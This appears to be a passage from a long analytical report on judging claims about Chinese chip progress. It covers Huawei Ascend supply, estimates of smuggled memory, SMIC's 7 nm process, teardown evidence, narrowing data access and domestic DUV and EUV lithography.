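Sources may want to impress investors or to play down progress that could bring new sanctions. Honest sources may know only their own part of the work, especially at Huawei, which keeps its chip teams apart. Reporters can reduce these risks by checking a source's account against public records, as Potkin did with the shared address, but they can't check a factory's yield this way.

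Government officials can draw on intelligence that nobody else has. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a US House committee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000. Kessler may have had better information about SMIC's factories, or he may have left out chips built from stockpiled TSMC dies, but outsiders cannot tell because he did not publish his evidence. He also had a reason to favour a low number, since it suggested that his agency's controls were working.

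### Estimating smuggled memory from two companies' revenue

Nobody publishes how much HBM still reaches China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimated the quantity from the accounts of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that publish their revenue every month. Analysts suspect that sharp increases in revenue came from selling restricted HBM to China, but higher revenue alone does not prove it.

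Epoch AI begins with a baseline for each distributor's normal revenue and treats everything above it as income from smuggled HBM. It converts that income into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. It then assumes that 80% goes to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. Finally, it works out how many chips the memory could supply:

chips = (extra revenue ÷ price per gigabyte) × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

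Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 80,000 chips, all of them the 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT. Elsewhere in its model, it assumes that 80% of packages work. If the same yield applies here, 80,000 chips would correspond to about $180 million of extra revenue, which buys 12 million gigabytes at $15 each. Huawei would receive 9.6 million of those gigabytes, and 7.7 million would end up in working chips.

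Epoch AI also has to assume which kind of memory the smugglers supplied, because older HBM would not fit the 950DT. It assumes they supplied HBM3 or HBM3E in both 2025 and 2026. It also assumes the 2025 supply went into that year's Ascend 910C chips, which leaves enough older, stockpiled memory to make another 150,000 of them in 2026. Smuggling therefore accounts, directly or indirectly, for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

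The baseline is the weakest step because memory has been scarce and its price has risen. A distributor could therefore report much higher revenue while selling the same quantity to the same lawful customers. Part of the increase may also come from products other than HBM.

The price matters just as much. Epoch AI calls $15 a gigabyte "very conservative" when estimating the cost of a much larger smuggling operation, because a low price keeps that cost down. In the revenue calculation, however, a low price makes the quantity look larger. At $30 a gigabyte, the same $180 million would supply only 40,000 chips. If half the extra revenue were also ordinary business, the number would fall to 20,000.

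Other errors could make the estimate too low. Smuggling through other distributors would not appear in these two companies' accounts, and Huawei might receive more than 80% of the memory. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as "a scenario rather than a point estimate". Its broader comparison with Nvidia depends little on the result, since removing all 230,000 chips would only widen a gap that is already about 25-fold.

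### How access has narrowed

Chinese authorities now publish less, and they block foreigners from some information that remains available inside China. MERICS found that disclosure has declined especially in areas of geopolitical competition, such as technology policy.

The databases that analysts use to trace company ownership were among the most important losses. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that Qichacha and Tianyancha no longer opened for users abroad. Wind, the leading financial data service, closed its company register to overseas users, although more than ten of them told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use its other data. From April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, limited foreign access to dissertations and conference papers, where engineers at state laboratories often describe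 their work in detail. The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reports that patents and procurement documents were also restricted.

Chinese government websites have also become less accessible. California Insider reports on a study that found more than half no longer open from abroad, though some of those may be badly maintained. Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, attributes deliberate blocking mainly to local offices responding to pressure from above over cybersecurity. Officials worry about ordinary hacking and about foreigners collecting and combining large amounts of public data. If local offices make many of these decisions, a document may be missing because one official was cautious, not because it describes a secret project.

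Researchers have found ways round some of the barriers. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes researchers connecting through Chinese internet addresses and buying files from vendors on the shopping site Taobao. Potkin's report shows that outsiders could still obtain company records in 2026. Research inside China also carries risks. In 2023 police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain, an American consultancy.

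On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry issued Notice No. 10, which put 14 foreign organisations, most of them defence companies, on its "unreliable entity list". They included TechInsights, the best-known teardown company. The notice also named nine TechInsights affiliates, in countries including Japan, South Korea and the United States. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), from a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, translates the notice in full.

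The notice bars the listed organisations from trade with China and from new investment there. It also forbids anyone in China to do business or cooperate with them, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information" (Xinhua, *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list*, 2025). Most earlier listings imposed only the bans on trade and investment. CISTEC thinks the ministry had TechInsights in mind when it added the ban on sharing data.

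The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the organisations of military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to TechInsights, but the last is the most likely, since Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) credits the company with a leading role in exposing Huawei's technology since 2023. The listing came six days after the news about the Ascend 910C. But the ministry announced sweeping controls on rare earths on the same day as the listing, so the listing may have been part of a wider retaliation that officials had planned earlier.

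In November, China removed or suspended measures against American organisations that it had listed in March and April, according to Reuters' *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities* (2025). Those changes did not cover the October listing, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce's addition to Unreliable Entity List including Exelis and TechInsights* (2025) records as in force.

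The ban has not stopped TechInsights from examining Huawei's phones, which are easy to buy and carry abroad. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), published in December 2025, two months after the listing, analyses the Kirin 9030. Ascend chips mostly go to data centres. TechInsights (2025) announced in August, before the ban, that it had a 910C, but any customer in China who passed it a newer chip would now be violating the notice. The listing therefore probably matters more for AI chips than for phones.

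SemiAnalysis's laboratory gives outsiders a second source of teardowns, but it competes with the older company, TechInsights. In its first public report, SemiAnalysis describes TechInsights as short of investment and up for sale. The rivalry is a reason to discount SemiAnalysis's view of TechInsights, but not its measurements. Both companies earn money from detailed findings. TechInsights' public summary gives its conclusion about N+3 but reserves the density comparisons for its own platform. SemiAnalysis published many more images and measurements free of charge, but kept part of its analysis for paying readers.

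## How can a claim of progress be checked?

A new chip or chipmaking machine goes through several stages between a first laboratory success and a product that customers would choose for its price. Claims about Chinese chips are often accurate about one stage, but readers assume a later one. To check a claim, an outsider has to work out which stage it refers to and what evidence would prove that the chip or machine has reached it.

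### From laboratory to market

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | A technique works under controlled conditions | Data that another laboratory can reproduce |
| Prototype | A complete device, or one main part of it, runs | A demonstration that outsiders can measure |
| Working sample | The device does its job, such as running software or printing a usable wafer | Outsiders test a sample or take it apart |
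| Customer trial | A customer tries it in its own factory or data centre | The customer confirms the trial and its result |
| First sales | Customers pay for it and use it | Contracts, accounts or a product on open sale |
| Volume production | The maker turns out large numbers month after month | Sales figures, or units with many different production dates |
| Competitive cost | Customers would choose it without subsidies or official pressure | Prices, margins and yields, or sales in a market open to foreign rivals |

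A chip and the machine that prints it go through these stages separately. SMIC's 7 nm chips went on sale while the company still depended on foreign lithography machines. A Chinese toolmaker can also sell a machine long before any chip made with it is sold.

Headlines tend to leave out the stages between a prototype and a commercial product. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex displayed a prototype of an EUV light source. Exhibition staff estimated that mass production of the light source, not of a complete lithography machine, was three to five years away, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). The experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade, but a reader who saw only "EUV", "breakthrough" and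 "three to five years" could easily conclude that it would have one soon.

Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul recalled the excitement a few years earlier when China claimed to have developed a lithography machine using 193 nm light. He said he had yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. He also said that a South Korean company, Esol, could truthfully announce that it had built an EUV light source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

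### "Mass production", "7 nm" and "90% domestic"

None of these phrases has an agreed definition. If a Chinese company had sold six immersion DUV machines to chip factories, it could honestly say that the machine was in mass production, because it was building a fixed design in series for paying customers. A factory manager could just as honestly disagree, because six machines are too few to equip one large factory and engineers might still be testing them.

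The company can also call its product a 7 nm machine, meaning that it can print the wiring of a 7 nm-class chip by using several exposures per layer. But the finest half-pitch it could print in a single exposure would be about 38 nm, which ASML's immersion machines have achieved for years.

If Chinese suppliers made 9,000 of a lithography machine's 10,000 parts, the machine would be 90% domestic by number of parts. But if the foreign parts included the lens and the laser, they might account for 60% of the cost, making the machine 40% domestic by value. If no Chinese company could replace the lens, an embargo on it would still halt production. Chinese suppliers may also use foreign glass or electronics in the parts that count as domestic.

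When Langdao's staff used the 90% figure for their prototype, they were describing only the light source. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about a whole machine. If the source made up a fifth of an EUV machine's parts, 90% of the source would be 18% of the machine's parts.

"Mass production" is just as ambiguous for chips. TrendForce (2025), citing the Chinese site Mydrivers, reported that Huawei's Ascend 910C entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025. That is accurate if Huawei was assembling the chip in large numbers, even if it did so entirely from stockpiled dies and memory stacks.

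Whether a process counts as "7 nm" also depends on which feature is measured. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that SMIC's N+3 process has wires as little as 32.5 nm apart, closer than on Intel's newest process, 18A. Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area, partly because Intel moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which allows more space between the wires on the front. N+3 is only about 5% denser than N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7 nm process, according to figures in Notebookcheck.

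### The bitcoin miner of 2022

Reports that SMIC was preparing a 7 nm process circulated well before outsiders had a chip to examine. Gu (2020) corrected them in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, tracing the mistake to SMIC itself, which had been comparing its new N+1 process favourably with competitors' 7 nm processes.

In July 2022 TechInsights found better evidence in a bitcoin-mining machine sold by MinerVa. It reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology to make the machine's chip. SemiAnalysis points out in *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* that MinerVa dated the start of production to July 2021 and had already described the product on its website that September.

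Sceptics questioned both the label and the importance of the find. Clarke noted in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that the industry had generally considered SMIC's process closer to 10 nm and had long known that customers were designing chips for it. TechInsights called the miner a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a "true" 7 nm process, which would also shrink the memory cells inside a logic die. A mining chip repeats a simple calculation and needs hardly any memory, so it is an easy chip to start with.

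SemiAnalysis, by contrast, wrote in the same month that SMIC had begun mass production. The miner's specifications suggest that its sales proved little about production volume. Each chip measures 19.3 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer holds roughly 3,500 of them. Each miner contains 360 chips, so one wafer would supply nearly ten miners if every chip worked. At that rate, MinerVa could have sold a thousand machines after buying just over a hundred wafers.

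Measurement settled the argument over the label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared the chip with TSMC's processes. SMIC had spaced its gates and wires like those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fins (the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors) even further apart. On spacing alone, then, it was a 10 nm process. But designers build logic out of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one operation, and the height of a cell depends on how many lines of wiring run across it:

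cell height = number of wiring tracks × distance between wires

TSMC's 10 nm cells were 8.25 tracks high and SMIC's were 6. With the same distance between wires, SMIC's cells were 27% shorter, so about 1.4 times as many cells of the same width would fit into a given area. SMIC also left less space between neighbouring cells. The result was a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of the first 7 nm processes at Samsung and TSMC. Jones concluded that SMIC had a 7 nm-class process. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights reached the same conclusion from cell height.

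The measurements did not show whose machines had made the chip. TechInsights titled its follow-up *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment & technologies*, but claimed in the text only that sanctions restricted access to the most advanced equipment. Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, also published by TechInsights, that a teardown reveals structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools. SemiAnalysis noted that almost all the equipment SMIC used at 14 nm would also work at 7 nm, and complained that the US Commerce Department had granted export licences for such equipment too freely.

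### The Mate 60 Pro and the question of scale

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights analysed a phone within about a day. The processor measured 107 square millimetres, and features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. Its smallest structures were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of 5 nm processes. TechInsights measured the spacing of the gates, fins and wires, classed the processor as 7 nm, and identified the process as SMIC's N+2.

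The Kirin chip was much stronger evidence than the miner. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as a process that supports a full system-on-chip, a die that combines general computing, graphics and other functions. The Kirin die also had more than five times the area of the miner's. A large manufacturer was selling the chip in an expensive phone, so SMIC had clearly reached the stage of first sales with a demanding product.

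The dispute then moved to volume. On 19 September 2023 Raimondo told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the announcement had upset her, and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, by van Gerven in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, closely paraphrased her in its headline but began by reporting that American authorities did not believe China could do it. A lack of evidence is a much weaker finding, because three weeks after the phone's launch few outsiders could have had evidence on SMIC's output, whether or not it was producing at scale.

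Raimondo's later statements had a different emphasis. By early October she was calling the phone "incredibly disturbing", according to Fortune (2023). In April 2024 she said in a television interview that the chip was "years behind" American ones, according to Fortune (2024). The statements are consistent, since a chip can trail the best in the world and still be more advanced than the US government had hoped to allow. But each would give a very different impression of Huawei's position if heard alone.

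The scale of SMIC's production became clear gradually, as Huawei released more phones with SMIC's chips and analysts estimated SMIC's output from other evidence. The later phones also let analysts test rumours that overstated SMIC's progress. Before a teardown in late 2024, people expected Huawei's Mate 70 series to have a 6 nm or even a 5 nm chip. TechInsights found a 7 nm Kirin 9020, with a die 15% larger than its predecessor's, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*. Huawei had improved the chip's design, but SMIC had not delivered a new process generation that year.

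### The Ascend 910C's foreign parts

Outsiders were wrong for longer about who made Huawei's AI chips, partly because AI chips are harder to buy than phones. They widely believed that SMIC made the dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C. Even Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* said the 910B had nothing to do with TSMC and attributed the 910C's logic dies to SMIC.

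TechInsights had already found the first physical evidence to the contrary in October 2024, when it took apart a 910B and identified a die made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. The design matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to two people cited in *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025). Sophgo was not under the same restrictions when it placed the order, so TSMC could treat it as an ordinary customer. But Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argued that TSMC should have refused the order because the design was evidently for AI, the customer had its headquarters in China, and there was an obvious risk that the chips would go to a company such as Huawei.

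TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei in October 2024. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying China with AI chips made at 7 nm or below. In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List, according to South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. On the same day, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced stricter rules on the checks that foundries must make.

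Heim counted nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and had probably reached Huawei, and SemiAnalysis estimated more than 2.9 million. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that government sources cited by CSIS put the number at more than two million. Each 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips if none failed. The headline's figure of about 750,000 would then imply that about a quarter of the potential chips were lost in assembly.

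Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China had acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips and sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Seven million stacks arrived in December 2024, before the compliance deadline for new American controls. Buyers had expected the controls for months because of press reports and official hints. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

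TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean memory in its 910C samples, which settled where the parts in those chips came from. The samples did not prove that every 910C had the same parts, because SemiAnalysis counted dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's production for 2024 and 2025. The chip's design was Chinese, but its most valuable parts were foreign, at least in the samples. In reporting the finding, Notebookcheck also stated that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but Freifeld had reported only a possible penalty of that size and no public action against the company.

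A stockpile of foreign parts makes progress look faster than it is until it runs out. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of its foreign stock during 2026. Ascend chips made after that should give a better idea of what Chinese factories can do.

The same question has come up over Huawei's next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, which has yet to be released. In September 2025 Huawei advertised "self-developed" high-bandwidth memory for its earlier 950 series, TrendForce reported. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by The Information that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The two reports may not conflict, because they concern different generations of chip and "self-developed" can also mean that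 Huawei designed the memory while another company made it.

The Information's report relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with its suppliers. They said packaging firms attach the memory to processors too weak for data centres. Under American rules, the legality of exporting such a package depends on its processor, so it can be shipped to Hong Kong legally. Couriers then carry it into mainland China, where technicians melt the solder and remove the memory. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, complained that the report gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names.

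Samsung and SK Hynix said they follow export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. TSMC had said the same of its own sales when it was under investigation. These denials can be true without settling the main question, because they concern direct sales and the parts can pass through other companies. Even if engineers eventually find Korean memory in a 960DT and identify its maker, they won't know who brought it to China.

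### Yield, volume and cost

Engineers needed only a few devices to prove that SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips and that TSMC had made dies for Huawei. But they can learn little from those devices about how many dies the factory had to throw away, how many it makes or what each one costs.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. A simple model assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random:

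yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so take 0.3 as an illustration:

| Chip | Area of one logic die | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| MinerVa bitcoin miner | 19.3 mm² | 94% |
| Kirin 9000s | 107 mm² | 73% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 30% |
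| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 14% |

At the same defect rate, a factory could therefore make mining chips easily but waste most of its large AI dies. Chip designers reduce the waste by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so real yields on AI chips would be higher than the model predicts. But a working phone chip is weak evidence that SMIC can make AI chips economically, which was TechInsights' objection to using N+3 in data centres.

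Production volume is just as hard to judge from one device. A wafer holds roughly 600 Kirin 9000s dies, so a million phones would need about 1,700 wafers if every die worked and about 2,300 at a yield of 73%. An engineer who cuts open one phone would find the same chip in either case, or if Huawei had made only ten thousand phones. Buying phones over many months and comparing their production dates would show whether output continued, but the total would still have to come from sales figures or estimates of factory capacity.

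Outsiders know least about cost. Yang, an analyst whom Fortune quoted in October 2023, thought Huawei and its partners were probably losing money on every chip because older equipment could take two or three times as long to make one. This fits what engineers know about multipatterning, but Yang inferred the loss from the manufacturing method, not from financial accounts. Production could continue even at a loss, since the state and Huawei may both be willing to pay for a secure supply.

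### Who gains from a claim

People who announce early results often have something to gain. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicising a prototype can attract money even when the equipment is far from commercial use. Ahn suspects that some announcements are also meant to persuade Washington that the controls have failed and might as well be lifted. Both professors were inferring motives from outside, and the prototype could be real even if they are right.

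The timing of a product launch can raise similar suspicions. At the September 2023 hearing, Congressman Darrell Issa told Raimondo that China had deliberately launched the Mate 60 Pro during her visit. He offered no evidence beyond the timing.

Sanctions give companies a reason to stay quiet. SemiAnalysis guessed in 2022 that SMIC had not mentioned its 7 nm process to investors for fear of the reaction abroad. On the same question, Abt said that TechInsights had no way of knowing, though it expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. Since a company might stay quiet either because it fears sanctions or because it has little to sell, SMIC's silence was poor evidence about its output. Huawei has a further reason for secrecy when its chips contain foreign parts, since naming the supplier could end the supply.

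Foreign officials and companies have their own interests. Officials can stress how far behind Chinese chips are when they want to show that export controls work, and stress the threat when they want more powers. A foreign chip supplier that wants to sell to China benefits if Chinese chips look strong, because the controls then appear to achieve little. Dramatic findings bring teardown companies subscribers, and Abt mentions the "incredible interest" that followed the miner's discovery. SemiAnalysis also campaigns on policy. Its 2025 report concluded that the controls had constrained Chinese production, and called for stricter enforcement and for sanctions on CXMT.

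A source with a stake in the outcome can still be right. TechInsights profited from publishing its measurements, and they held up. Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. TSMC had good reason to play down its part in Huawei's AI chips, which makes its reply accepting TechInsights' identification of the 910C's die more credible.

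## How far has Chinese lithography come?

China is trying to replace foreign lithography machines, both immersion DUV and EUV, with its own. In July 2026 journalists reported that a state-owned company had begun to build immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Chinese engineers have also built an EUV prototype that produces light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. Most of what outsiders know about both machines comes from a few unnamed people.

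### Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and the 28 nm machine

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography machines since 2002. Of the machines it sells regularly, the best uses 193 nm light without a layer of water and is suitable for making 90 nm chips. An immersion machine is much harder to build because it has to hold a film of water between the lens and a fast-moving wafer without leaving bubbles or droplets, which would spoil the pattern.

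The state missed its goal of having a Chinese immersion machine for the 28 nm node by 2020. The tightest wiring in a 28 nm chip repeats about every 90 nm, so such a machine can print it in one exposure. Chinese media reported in 2020 that SMEE would deliver one in 2021, and in 2023 that it would do so by the end of that year. In December 2023 a state-owned investor in SMEE announced that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, but no chip factory confirmed that it was using one.

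In September 2024 the industry ministry listed a Chinese 193 nm machine in a catalogue of new equipment, giving its resolution as 65 nm and its overlay as 8 nm. Overlay is the error in placing one layer on top of another, but some readers wrongly concluded that the machine could make 8 nm chips. If a factory prints a 38 nm pattern in two passes, the gap between neighbouring lines is about 19 nm, and an 8 nm error would use up about two-fifths of it. The machine was therefore unsuitable for the multipatterning that SMIC uses for its 7 nm-class chips.

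### From Yuliangsheng's trial to Aishengna's production

In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from another company, SiCarrier's affiliate Yuliangsheng. The Russian state news agency Sputnik recalled the report in *媒體：中國開始生產自主研發的DUV光刻機，預計年內交付* (2026), adding that engineers were still testing and adjusting the machine at the time and hoped to reach commercial volume production in about 2027. A trial at SMIC is better evidence than an announcement by the maker because the foundry has to spend its own engineers' time on it, but the foundry could still reject the machine.

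The Information first reported on 27 July 2026 that a company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, and the next day Potkin named the company as Aishengna. According to The Information, it planned to build about five machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027, and deliver them to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

Potkin's single source said the machine would need further testing and was far from matching ASML's. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT did not respond to her questions.

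Reports disagree about whether any machines had arrived. Digitimes's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published two days after Potkin's report, says Aishengna had already delivered its first five and factories had started validating them. In November, *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), from the financial site CFi, still described the five as expected during 2026. CFi may only have repeated the figures from July, so its report does little to settle the matter.

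During validation, which usually takes months, a factory prints test wafers on the new machine, measures the errors and compares the results with those from a machine it already trusts. So even if Digitimes is right, the machines had only reached customer trials. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the programme as moving towards "limited commercial deployment", which fits the evidence better than "mass production".

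ASML's shares fell more than 8% during trading on 27 July and closed 5.8% lower. The news about Chinese lithography may not explain the whole loss, because the American memory maker SanDisk fell more than 11% the same day. Analysts quoted in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) did not regard the Chinese machines as ASML's greatest problem.

### How the Chinese immersion machine compares

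ASML delivered 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). Aishengna plans to make about 4% as many in 2026 and about 15% as many in 2027. James (2026) makes the same comparison in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, rounding ASML's figure to 130.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Even if Aishengna builds 20 working machines in 2027, they will replace less than half of a year's imports at that rate.

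Outsiders have no measurements of how well the machine works. Cao Bo, an AI scholar whom the Hong Kong agency interviewed, put it at the level of ASML's machines of 10 to 15 years ago. He thought it was one or two generations behind in overlay, speed and stability. He is not a lithography specialist, and the agency reported no test results.

If Cao is right, the Chinese machine is comparable to one that ASML sold between 2011 and 2016. That is less of a disadvantage in China than elsewhere, because Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's newest immersion machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a podcast interview that the DUV machines it sells to China use a platform from 2015, and that ASML has gone through eight generations of technology since then. ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) ("How far is China from an EUV machine?") reported the interview on 27 November. On these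 figures, Aishengna's machine could be about level with the best that Chinese factories can import, or up to four years behind it.

Low speed and poor overlay matter more in multipatterning, because each layer needs several exposures that have to line up. A machine that makes good 28 nm chips may therefore be a poor choice for 7 nm chips, even though its lens can print the lines.

Factories using a Chinese machine would still depend on other imports. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An embargo on resist could therefore stop production on Chinese machines as well as foreign ones.

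For now, the machine is mainly useful as insurance against losing access to foreign machines or their servicing. In late 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence covering two of ASML's DUV models (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Chinese factories can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di under licence, but Low and colleagues report that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end that. Potkin points out that Chinese factories would also need an alternative if Western governments stopped foreign companies from servicing the machines already in China.

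Some Chinese headlines about "domestic lithography machines" concern much simpler equipment. In November 2026 a company in Jiangsu prepared 14 machines for customers that included a Japanese maker of tiny mechanical sensors, according to ifeng's *国产光刻机出海潮！海思光刻机11月集中交付* (2026). These machines hold the mask against the wafer or just above it and have no lens to shrink the pattern, so they print features of around a micrometre rather than tens of nanometres. The company's name, 江苏海思, shares two characters with the Chinese name of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, so readers could easily mistake the deliveries for a Huawei breakthrough.

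### What an EUV machine needs

An EUV machine needs a different design from a DUV machine because air and glass absorb EUV light. The light must travel through a vacuum, and the machine must use mirrors instead of lenses. According to Low and colleagues, each of ASML's machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers.

Even the best mirrors absorb much of the light. Each consists of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and reflects at most about 70% of the EUV light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, roughly the number in ASML's machines, only about 2% of the light would remain:

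0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

Other losses reduce the share further. Small bumps on a mirror also scatter light and blur the pattern, so the surface must be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. ASML buys its mirrors from Carl Zeiss of Germany, which takes months to make them.

The mask is a mirror too, with the circuit pattern on top. A speck of dirt or a flaw buried under its reflective layers can show up on every chip. Machines called stages carry the mask and the wafer past the beam. Because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold, the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer, and the two must stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

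An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose delivers only about a fourteenth as many photons to the resist. If too few land on a narrow line, random variation from spot to spot leaves gaps or rough edges. Chipmakers can reduce these errors with a larger dose, but then each wafer takes longer.

Fouquet said in his November interview that the gap lies in the optics, the light source, precision control and long-term stable operation, as well as in building a machine. An EUV prototype may therefore be many years from factory use even when each of its main parts works.

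### Laser-driven and discharge-driven light

ASML's light source fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 200,000°C. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects and directs into the rest of the machine. Tin also lands on the mirror, so the source constantly cleans it with hydrogen.

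A discharge-driven source gets most of its energy from an electric current. In the usual design, a small laser evaporates tin from an electrode, and a powerful current then passes through the vapour, compressing and heating it until it gives off EUV light. This avoids the very large laser that ASML's method needs, so the source can be smaller and use less electricity. But the hot plasma forms close to the electrodes, wearing them down and throwing off debris, and the heat makes it hard to increase the power. ASML used a discharge source in its first research machines and switched to lasers for production. The Japanese company Ushio makes discharge sources for inspecting masks, which takes much less light.

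Reports in 2025 credited Huawei with a trial EUV machine that used a discharge source. The hardware news site TechPowerUp also said that SMIC was working with Huawei to fit EUV machines into its production, but acknowledged open questions about the machine's resolution and speed. A much more detailed Reuters report that December described a machine that had not produced a working chip. It is unclear whether the reports concern the same machine.

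### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters revealed that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. Its builders first tried to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they made theirs many times larger to increase its power.

Most of the main claims come from the same two people:

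| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines and finished it in early 2025 | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| It produces EUV light but has not produced working chips | The same two people |
| Its builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand | The same two people |
| It also contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon of Japan | One of the two, and another source |
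| An institute in Changchun made it possible to feed the light into the optical system | One of the two |
| The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028 | The same two people |
| 2030 is more realistic | People close to the project, number not given |

The two people may have heard the same things from the same colleagues. Reuters did not publish a photograph or a measurement, and Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions. The admission that the machine had produced no chips makes the account somewhat more credible, because people trying to exaggerate the project would probably have left it out.

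Public records support parts of the story, showing that Chinese institutes were working seriously on EUV and that ASML equipment was on sale, but they don't show that the prototype works. Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's work on light sources, joined the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, and patent filings show that his team there applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 the institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Reuters also found that an auction site owned by Alibaba had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

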